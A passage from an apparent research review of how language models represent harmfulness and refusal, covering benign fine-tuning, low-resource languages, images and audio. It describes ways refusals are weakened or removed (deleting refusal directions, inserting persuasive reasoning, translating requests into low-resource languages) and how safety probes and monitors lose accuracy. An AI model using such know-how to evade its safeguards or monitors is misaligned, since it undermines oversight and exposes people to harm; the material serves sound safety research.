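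The evidence for the other two models is less conclusive. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions reproduced 54% of the refusal effect, compared with 38% for the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to determine whether refusal draws on less moral content than judgement does. For GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, the evidence about harm is only correlational. During its reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content. In such a model, the harm signal at the end of the request does not fix the decision, because the reasoning that follows can change it. Inserting an argument that a request was harmful made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests. Inserting the opposite argument made it answer 6 of 10 harmful ones, or 5 of 10 when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test.

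The angle between the refusal and judgement directions did not predict that Llama would behave differently. At the template's last token, their cosine was 0.08 in Llama, 0.10 in OLMo and 0.32 in Qwen, so the directions were closest to perpendicular in Llama, where removing refusal damaged judgement most. Low cosines are also unsurprising at this position. The hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but most of their variation there lies in about 8 to 15 dimensions. Unrelated directions in so few dimensions often have cosines well above 0.1 in absolute value, and Reblitz-Richardson's thresholds for treating a cosine as larger than chance would usually produce were 0.41 to 0.51.

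## Fine-tuned models that still recognise harm but refuse less

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues examined which of the two had happened in 138 fine-tuned models. They started from eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B, three dense Qwen3 models and a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model. They used five training datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general or coding instructions with answers, GSM8K contains mathematics word problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Each run used 1,600 examples, and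 they ran each setup with three random seeds. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In 18 runs on Llama and Qwen3-8B, they updated all the weights.

Two language models then judged each fine-tuned model's answers to 288 harmful requests. Cao and colleagues count a run as weakening refusal if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 runs. The result depended heavily on the training data. Among the LoRA runs, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 24, Dolly in 21 and Code-Alpaca in 18. GSM8K weakened it only in the three OLMo runs, and MedQA never did.

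### Separation and retention

For each original chat model, Cao and colleagues fitted logistic probes at the request's last token and at the template's last token, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. On held-out requests from these sources, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the original models at both positions.

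An AUROC that close to 1 hardly changes when the two classes move closer together. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured the separation

d′ = (m_H − m_N) / s,

where m_H and m_N are the probe's mean scores for harmful and harmless requests, and s is their pooled standard deviation. Retention compares this separation before and after fine-tuning:

retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model.

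A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the classes as well as before. Each model's figure is the median over its deeper layers.

Suppose d′ is 8 in the original model and the scores are normally distributed. The AUROC is then Φ(8/√2), which rounds to 1. If fine-tuning halves d′ to 4, the AUROC is still 0.998, but retention is 0.5.

A frozen probe tests whether the original model's harmfulness direction still separates harmful from harmless requests, while a refitted probe tests whether any direction does. Suppose that harmful requests average (8, 0) in the original model and harmless ones (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so that the probe uses only the first coordinate. Fine-tuning then moves only the harmful average, to (3, 7). The frozen probe's d′ falls from 8 to 3, a retention of 0.38, while a refitted probe reaches √(3² + 7²) = 7.6, a retention of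 0.95. The information is still in the hidden states, but anything that depends on the old direction, possibly including the model's own later layers, receives a much weaker signal.

### An intact signal at the request, a weaker one before the answer

The two positions gave very different results.

| Frozen probe | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
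| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold where refusal weakened | at most 3% | median 39% |
| Rank correlation of retention with the rise in compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |

The most compliant model was a Ministral-8B trained on Code-Alpaca, which complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3%. The frozen probe still had an AUROC of 0.999 in this model at the request's last token. Retention was 1.03 at that token and 0.45 at the template's last token.

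When fine-tuning weakened refusal, the hidden states at the request typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless means, but the gap along the probe's direction remained. At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while harmless ones stayed where they were, which shrank the gap between the means. The scores also spread out, because some harmful requests moved much further than others.

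Within each of the eight models, every run that weakened refusal had lower retention at the template's last token than every run that did not. The margin was sometimes tiny (0.45 against 0.46 in OLMo). Retention levels are of little use for comparing different models, because five Gemma runs that raised compliance by at most 8 points had retentions of 0.42 to 0.50, lower than any Qwen3-32B run that weakened refusal.

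The change also came early. Cao and colleagues tracked some runs step by step. In those that ended with weaker refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 200 training examples and was 0.45 at the end. Compliance had risen by 9 points after 200 examples and by 22 points at the end.

### A bank-robbery request in two fine-tuned models

One of the harmful requests is for instructions on robbing a bank. Cao and colleagues scaled its scores so that 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is that model's average for harmful ones.

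| Llama-3.1-8B | Score at the template's last token | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.02 | refuses |
| Trained on Alpaca | 0.52 | begins to plan the robbery |
| Trained on GSM8K | 1.01 | refuses |

At the request's last token, the frozen probe still classified the request as harmful in both fine-tuned models.

Other requests followed the same pattern. Where refusal weakened, the harmful requests that models answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the request's last token, the answered ones still scored 0.95. The original model's scores did little to predict which requests would be answered after fine-tuning, so the answered ones were not mainly requests that had already been borderline.

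However, no single cut-off determines whether the model refuses. In the same Alpaca-trained Llama, a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell to 0.30, well below the bank robbery request, but the model still refused it.

### Refitted probes, other requests and a probe for length

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other probes and other requests. The table gives median retention.

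| Measurement | Request, refusal weakened | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted linear probe | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen neural-network probe | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Requests matched in length | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

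Fitting a new linear probe recovers nearly half of the loss at the template's last token but can't recover the rest. The recovered part of the signal had moved to another direction, as in the invented example.

The probe in the last row predicts whether a request is longer than the median for its class, as a control for changes unrelated to harm. At the template's last token it lost separation even where refusal held, so fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. But the harmfulness probe kept more separation than the length probe where refusal held and much less where refusal weakened, which a general disturbance doesn't explain.

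At the request's last token, the length probe survived fine-tuning as well as the harmfulness probe did. Training on 1,600 ordinary examples apparently leaves many features of a request readable, including harmfulness. This is evidence against the idea that the models refuse less because they have forgotten what is harmful, but it doesn't suggest that the harmfulness signal is especially robust.

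### Three sizes of Qwen3

The three dense Qwen3 models had the same fine-tuning, so they can be roughly compared by size. The second row is the average of the nine runs on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca.

| | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance before fine-tuning | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Average after training on instruction data | 27.4% | 18.8% | 17.1% |
| Runs that weakened refusal, out of 15 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
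| Retention at the request's last token | 1.01–1.03 | 0.97–1.01 | 1.00–1.02 |
| Retention at the template's last token, refusal weakened | 0.44–0.53 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Retention at the template's last token, refusal held | 0.62–0.89 | 0.51–0.85 | 0.88–0.99 |

The signal at the request shows no trend with model size, but the AUROC rounds to 1.000 at all three sizes, which leaves almost no room for one. Any advantage of the larger models would appear only on harder requests, such as the matched pairs in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*.

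Compliance after fine-tuning was lower in the two larger models, with most of the drop between 8B and 14B. Chance also has a large effect, since the three Code-Alpaca runs at 14B ended with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% compliance. Retention at the template's last token is lowest at 14B and highest at 32B. The models' safety training also differed. Alibaba distilled the two smaller models from larger Qwen3 models and trained the 32B model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so comparing the three can't show how much size contributes.

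### Harder requests

AdvBench and HarmBench differ from Dolly and Alpaca in style as well as harmfulness, and fine-tuning a model doesn't change the text of the requests. A probe that had learned only the style could therefore stay as accurate after fine-tuning as one that had learned to detect harm. Matching the requests by length rules out length as a cue, but not other differences in style.

Even before fine-tuning, the probes were weaker on unseen sources. With the original threshold, a monitor reading the request's last token would have flagged only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests, along with 1% to 6% of the hard harmless prompts from OR-Bench. At the template's last token, it would have flagged 97% to 99% of the harmful requests but also 47% to 83% of the harmless ones, which fits the view that this position reflects an inclination to refuse. Fine-tuning then lowered the AUROC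 at the request's last token by at most 0.07, so the probes kept most of their ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

The two positions differ less on XSTest, whose safe prompts sound unsafe. In the LoRA runs that weakened refusal in the four Qwen3 models, median retention at the template's last token was 0.94 to 1.01, although full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B lowered it to 0.79. The losses may be small because the original models also lean towards refusing the safe prompts, so fine-tuning could lower the scores of safe and unsafe prompts alike and preserve the gap between them. The signal at the request stayed intact except in Ministral, where retention on XSTest fell to 0.80.

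Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, chose harder requests from the start. They found that word counts alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992, so they took both classes from a single collection, where word counts reached only 0.834 to 0.846. They then applied frozen probes to six chat models after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Across four depths and three seeds per model, this made 72 measurements:

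- AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995 and beat the word-count classifier in 67 cases.
- At the original threshold, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 cases, when guessing would give 50%.

After fine-tuning, the probes still mostly ranked harmful requests above benign ones, but the original threshold no longer separated them well. The AUROC figures are somewhat inflated because the probes were trained on the same requests. On new requests in Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for word counts, so the weakest probes were barely better than word counts. Choosing a new threshold from harmless requests only partly helped, raising average balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.71.

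Shire and Kim found that thresholds mostly produced extra false alarms after ordinary model updates, whereas the probes of Cao and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues mainly missed harmful requests or lost accuracy overall. Duan avoided the threshold problem by measuring the share of harmful prompts a probe catches at a 1% false-positive rate. On a test where the original probes had a median AUROC of 0.946, updates lowered this share by a median of 10 percentage points. That figure includes quantised models, which lost very little, so the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger.

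Lee and colleagues also fitted new probes to three base models and their chat versions, using identical input. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models. Models without any safety training therefore separate harmful and benign requests almost as well, although later training cut the probe error by roughly half. Since so much of the signal comes from pretraining, finding it after fine-tuning is weak evidence that any safety training remains.

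### Whether the weaker signal causes the compliance

Other studies also found that models still recognise harm after fine-tuning makes them refuse less. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their harmfulness signal, and other researchers report that audio models also keep detecting harm after fine-tuning. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama-3-8B model trained on harmless data shifted a lot along a compliance direction but only very slightly along a harmfulness direction. The two shifts are only roughly comparable, because a unit along one direction may not mean the same as a unit along the other.

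None of this shows that the change at the template's last token causes the model to comply. If the score there mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, its correlation of −0.87 with compliance arises partly because both measure refusal. The early fall in retention doesn't show causation either, because a model's tendency to refuse can weaken for some time before its answers change.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 Alpaca examples, then converted the hidden state at each layer into scores for possible first words of a reply. For harmful requests, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal. That is hardly enough to teach a model which requests are harmful, so the fine-tuned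 model probably still represented the difference between harmful and benign requests.

They then copied the hidden state at the template's last token from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal words over compliance words. A nearly complete recovery is expected here, because the model computes its first word directly from that state. In five of the eight models that Cao and colleagues studied, the loss at this token was visible by halfway through the layers, so the recovery doesn't mean that the whole change happens in the final layer.

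Copying the safety-trained model's state for a harmful request into the fine-tuned model restored less refusal when the state came from an earlier layer. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers could still turn that state towards compliance, so at least part of the change must lie in those layers or in what they take from earlier tokens.

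## Whether the harmfulness signal carries over to other languages

Translating a request changes its words but not what the user wants. If a model represents harm and not just English wording, the harmfulness signal should still be present after translation. But models often don't refuse translated versions of requests they refuse in English, at least in low-resource languages, for which little training text exists.

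Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured the gap in 23 languages, which they grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%.

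| Harmful requests refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

There are two main explanations. The model may separate harmful from harmless requests as well as in English but give both lower scores, so that harmful ones no longer reach the level at which it refuses. Or the signal itself may be weaker. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 2 in every language and that the model refuses above 4:

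| Invented language | Mean harmful score | Mean harmless score | AUROC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 0 | 0.998 | 98% |
| A | 3 | −5 | 0.998 | 31% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.76 | 16% |

In language A, lowering the threshold to −1 restores refusal to 98% with few false alarms. In language B, a threshold low enough to catch 98% of harmful requests would also flag 84% of harmless ones.

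### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether refusal works the same way in different languages. They translated harmful requests, mainly from AdvBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca into 13 languages with Google Translate. Deleting a refusal direction found with English requests made models comply with harmful requests far more often in the other languages too. Directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well.

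Yoruba was a partial exception. The models already complied with 57% to 83% of harmful Yoruba requests. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B only lowered its compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, while compliance in most other languages fell to zero.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The last column shows how often the model complied in English after she deleted the direction found in each language.

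| Language | Compliance before | English direction deleted | English direction added | Compliance in English without this language's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 99.8% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 93.2% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 5.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 33.2% |

The English direction affects refusal in all four languages, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English. Deleting the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir to 72% instead of raising it. This is likely because the model refuses so rarely in Bashkir that the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests reflects little refusal.

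The languages therefore seem to share a refusal mechanism that low-resource requests rarely activate. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) supports this by disabling shared safety-related pathways in two 8B models. Languages that shared more of these pathways with high-resource languages initially had stronger refusals, and their refusals weakened more when the pathways were disabled.

It is still unclear why harmful requests in low-resource languages fail to trigger refusal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, which they measured with the silhouette score. The score is near 1 for two compact, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 in English and 0.22 to 0.32 in four other languages. But Yoruba had the highest score of those four, even though the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and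 only 3.5% in German.

### Harmful requests that score too low

In a more direct test, Aziz and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from all ten high-resource languages together and used it to score requests in other languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored above harmless ones, but below harmful requests in high-resource languages. Adding the direction to the hidden states restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger amount.

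These results fit the first explanation, so they tried to repair refusal by resetting a threshold:

1. They found a harmfulness direction in each high-resource language and combined the ten into a classifier.
2. They calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.
3. When it flagged a request, they added the harmfulness direction to the model's hidden states. Otherwise they deleted that direction.

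In the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. This closed about half the gap with high-resource languages. The method also raised refusal of harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and three regional languages from 6–16% to 60–89%, so its success doesn't depend on machine translation.

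However, the threshold is part of the added classifier, and the model itself can fail for other reasons. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier missed. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier flagged but the model still didn't refuse after the direction was added. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, and Qwen still failed to refuse 62% of those.

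In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found a similar gap between recognition and refusal in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model built for English and Indian languages. They used 100 matched pairs in English and five Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the directions for the other languages. Adding a harmfulness direction at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones.

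The harmfulness signal pointed in nearly the same direction in English and the Indian languages, but it was somewhat weaker in the Indian languages. The difference between the harmful and harmless means was 37.4 units long in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

The languages diverged later in the network. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm. The overlap between the English and Indian-language lists, as a share of all experts on either list, fell from 0.43 in the middle of the network to 0.03 in the last layer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in other models, where languages share the most in the middle layers but safety signals are strongest in the late ones. A model could therefore recognise harm in the same way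 across languages but still fail to refuse in some of them.

### Little of the English direction in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, obtained much less encouraging results for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language, Oppong and colleagues computed the difference r_ℓ between the means for harmful and safe requests, and measured how much of the English difference r_en it retained:

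retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en).

If r_en is (10, 0) and r_ℓ is (1, 8), the retained share is 10%, although the classes are still about 8 units apart in the other language. A low share therefore shows that little of the signal lies along the English direction, but the signal may still be present in other directions.

The retained share for the translated requests was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Cultural adaptation made little consistent difference.

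Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. They note that the difference vectors for translated and culturally adapted requests were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. But both vectors subtract the same average for safe requests, so if harmful and safe requests differ in topic or form, the vectors will be similar even if the model doesn't represent harm. A weak harmfulness signal, or one along another direction, would explain the low retained shares at least as well as a failure to act on the signal would.

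They also conflict with the results of Aziz and colleagues. A negative share means that harmful requests score lower than safe ones on average, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that harmful and safe requests in both Swahili and Amharic separated well above chance in Qwen and Llama. The methods differ in ways that could matter. Aziz and colleagues combined directions from ten languages and chose a layer for each model, while Oppong and colleagues used English alone and reported layer 16 throughout. The two studies also used different requests. AdvBench and Alpaca instructions differ in many ways besides harm, and those differences may survive translation.

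### Harmless requests that sound harmful

As in English, the result may depend on which harmless requests the harmful ones are compared with. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained logistic probes on English requests and applied them to nine other languages. One test used AdvBench and Alpaca, and the other used the unsafe and safe prompts from XSTest. The table gives the AUROC for each test and a score for translation quality.

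| Language | Translation score | Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench/Alpaca | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Aya-Expanse-8B, AdvBench/Alpaca | Aya-Expanse-8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
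| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The AUROC never fell below 0.91 with easy negatives. With XSTest, it stayed above 0.93 in the high- and medium-resource languages but fell sharply in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. In Qwen, the 95% interval for Amharic is 0.50 to 0.60, so the probe may be no better than guessing there.

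Changing a monitor's threshold doesn't improve how well it ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. If the threshold were set in each language to catch 88% of XSTest's unsafe prompts (the average refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages), a monitor with Qwen's AUROCs would also flag about 1% of the safe prompts in French, 52% in Swahili and 83% in Amharic. These estimates assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes.

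The paper describes XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, but Röttger and colleagues wrote them to be unsafe. Since Balani and Panda label them harmful in the experiment, the error seems to affect only the description. Balani and Panda also say that the two tests differ only in how closely form follows meaning, but the harmful requests also change, from AdvBench instructions to XSTest prompts. Some of the drop may therefore come from the new harmful requests rather than the harder negatives.

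### Translation and tokenisation

Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts with a small model of 600 million parameters. To check the quality of the translations, they translated them back into English and measured how many short character sequences the results shared with the originals (the chrF score). Languages with lower scores tended to have larger drops in AUROC, but in Qwen this correlation was no longer significant without Amharic. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same score, yet Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. After they removed the linear effect of chrF, the correlation between resource level and the drop in AUROC was still about 0.70 in both models (p = 0.03–0.04).

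The chrF score can miss the errors that matter for XSTest. A translation of "kill a Python process" might use a word that only means taking a life, and translating it back would still give "kill". The prompt would score well even though speakers of the language would find it odd or alarming. Wordplay of this kind may translate better into French than into Amharic, for reasons unrelated to the model under test.

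Tokenisation is another possible cause. For each word of the English original, Qwen's tokeniser uses 1.07 tokens in Mandarin, 5.16 in Amharic and 8.19 in Telugu. Splitting words into many fragments could make them harder for a model to interpret. When Balani and Panda controlled for tokens per word as well as chrF, the correlation between resource level and the drop fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was significant. Tokens per word alone correlated with the drop at 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya, but only the Aya correlation was significant. Neither was significant after they controlled for chrF and resource level. Hindi needs slightly more tokens than Amharic in Qwen, but its drop was only 0.069. Nine languages, three of them low-resource, are too few to separate the effects of tokenisation and resource level.

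### The same requests in translation

Another problem is that Balani and Panda tested each probe on translations of the same 450 English requests they had trained it on. With so few requests and so many coordinates, a probe can fit even random labels, and it could then succeed in French if each translation has nearly the same hidden state as its English original. The fall in Amharic may therefore show that Qwen represents Amharic sentences less like their English originals in general, rather than that it loses the harmfulness signal in particular. A control probe trained on random labels would help to distinguish these possibilities.

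The choice of token also affects what the test measures. Balani and Panda read the last token after applying the chat template, and on XSTest they used layer 23 of Qwen's 28. They describe this as a measure of harmfulness, but Zhao and colleagues found that this position mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. A model that detects harm in Swahili requests but is unlikely to refuse them could produce the same drop. Repeating the test at the last token of the request would show whether detection had weakened.

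A probe trained in English can also fail because the signal has moved to another direction. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) avoided this by fitting separate probes in 18 languages, using 385 AdvBench requests, each paired with a harmless version of similar structure and length. In three models, the AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward in all but the lowest-resource group of languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the late layers. These probes also read a template token, so the late failure may again reflect refusal. But the results suggest that no single explanation fits all languages. In Swahili or Hindi, a model can have a usable signal and still comply with a harmful request, while in Yoruba the signal may be largely missing.

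### Whether the model understands the request

A model can't represent the harm in a request it doesn't understand. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested this in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models correctly identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. For requests the models understood, harmful answers were about as common in those languages as in English (71.0% versus 67.9%). For requests they didn't understand, harmful answers were less common than in English (53.7% versus 63.8%).

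*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that four open models had refusal rates 40 to 93 percentage points lower in Somali than in English. For three of them, most Somali replies were incoherent, off-topic or otherwise impossible to classify as refusal or compliance. Counting every missing refusal as compliance would therefore overstate the immediate danger and hide a failure to understand the language.

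### Larger models

There is little evidence on how model size affects how much languages share the harmfulness signal. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides the most direct comparison, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states down into many separate features. Features related to toxic text overlapped somewhat more between languages in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. The overlap was strongest among European languages. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

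The results of Wang and colleagues and of Ivanova can be roughly compared within Qwen2.5. The 14B model refused harmful Yoruba requests more often than the 7B model, complying with 61.5% of them compared with 74.0%. But its silhouette score for Yoruba was lower, at 0.085 compared with 0.288. The two studies may have used activations from different layers, which could account for some of the difference.

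Larger models answer better in low-resource languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the average correctness of Llama's answers in these languages rose from 2.67 out of 5 at 8B to 4.01 at 70B, while in English it rose only from 4.48 to 4.80. Better understanding should help larger models recognise some harmful requests that smaller ones miss, but when they fail to refuse, their answers could also be more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

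## Harm recognition for images and audio

An image or a recording passes through a separate network before it reaches the language model, unlike a translated request, which still arrives as text. This extra step can make the model miss harm that it would recognise in writing.

### How an image or a recording becomes tokens

An encoder turns patches of an image, or short slices of sound, into vectors. A projector then converts these vectors to the width of the language model's hidden states, and they join the text tokens in one sequence, which the layers process as they would process text alone. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) describes two designs that differ in how they handle the encoder's output. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the output of a speech encoder with a two-layer network, while Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output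 on unmodified.

Images usually come before the request, and information flows only forwards, so the hidden states at the image tokens can't depend on what the user asks. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) changed the request given to Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B and found that the image tokens' hidden states stayed exactly the same. A probe that needs both the image and the whole request therefore has to use hidden states from the end of the prompt.

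Harm can get lost at three points:

- The encoder may miss it, for example when the warning label on a bottle is too small to read.
- The encoder may capture it, but the resulting vectors may lie far from the region of activation space where the model learned to refuse written requests.
- The image and the request may each be harmless alone. Asking for the warmest place to put one's hands is ordinary until the photograph shows an open fire.

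Most of the evidence is about where the vectors lie and the combination of image and request. When a model misreads a scene, the error could start in the encoder or in the language model's layers.

### Harmful pictures and harmful words in pictures

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures with text in ten vision-language models, using 472 harmful goals that models consistently refuse when they are written as text. In one condition, the text prompt asked only for the steps of the activity shown, and the harmful content was in the image. Refusal rates across the models ranged from 10% to 93% when the image was a harmful picture, and from 61% to 100% when it contained the harmful request as written words. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rates were 57.8% and 89.2%.

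Models can read text in images, and the refusal mechanism they learned from text then seems to respond to it. The lower rates for pictures are harder to interpret, because some pictures may convey less of the harmful goal than the words do. For example, a photograph of a man beside a car doesn't establish that he is stealing it.

Li and colleagues also searched for "safety neurons", single coordinates inside a layer whose activity affects refusal. Using harmful text, they found 48 to 130 per model. Fixing these neurons at their average values for safe requests lowered refusal of harmful written requests by 43 percentage points on average. It also lowered refusal of harmful pictures with neutral text by 20 points, so the response to pictures depends partly on the same neurons. A search using harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect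 on new images.

The paper's claim that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50 is less convincing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, deleting the best visual direction lowered refusal by 30 points, compared with 5 for a random direction. Deleting 50 visual directions lowered it by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random ones. The difference from random deletion was therefore about the same for 50 directions (28 points) as for one (25 points). Deleting five text directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, which is weak evidence that those five contain the text signal.

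How a model represents a harmful request about an image can depend on the task as well as the picture. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen3-VL, harmful requests to locate something in an image lay closer to the region associated with compliance than matched questions about the same content did. On a scale that rises towards refusal, fine-tuning moved the harmful requests from 0.23 to 0.56 and the harmless ones only from 0.15 to 0.25. Training can therefore help a model separate the two more clearly, although this scale may measure an inclination to refuse more than recognition of harm.

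### Spoken requests

Speech seems to reach the region that the text signal occupies. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, converted 588 pairs of harmful and benign requests to speech and played them to five audio models. They measured each model's inclination to refuse by its first token:

G = log [P(refusal openings) / P(compliance openings)],

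where refusal openings include "Sorry" and compliance openings include "Sure".

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a difference-of-means direction separated harmful from benign audio requests with an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every layer tested. Deleting it at layer 16 lowered G by 7.1, which divides the ratio of refusal to compliance by about 1,200. Deleting it at layer 8 lowered G by only 0.1, even though the classes were almost perfectly separable there too. A direction fitted only on written requests had 99% of the effect of the audio direction at layer 16.

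The near-perfect AUROC may partly reflect differences in the form of the requests, because only the benign requests came from templates. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with the safe prompts from XSTest, its effect on G at layer 16 fell from 7.1 to 1.8. The recordings were also synthetic voices reading text aloud, so the result may not hold for noisy or natural speech.

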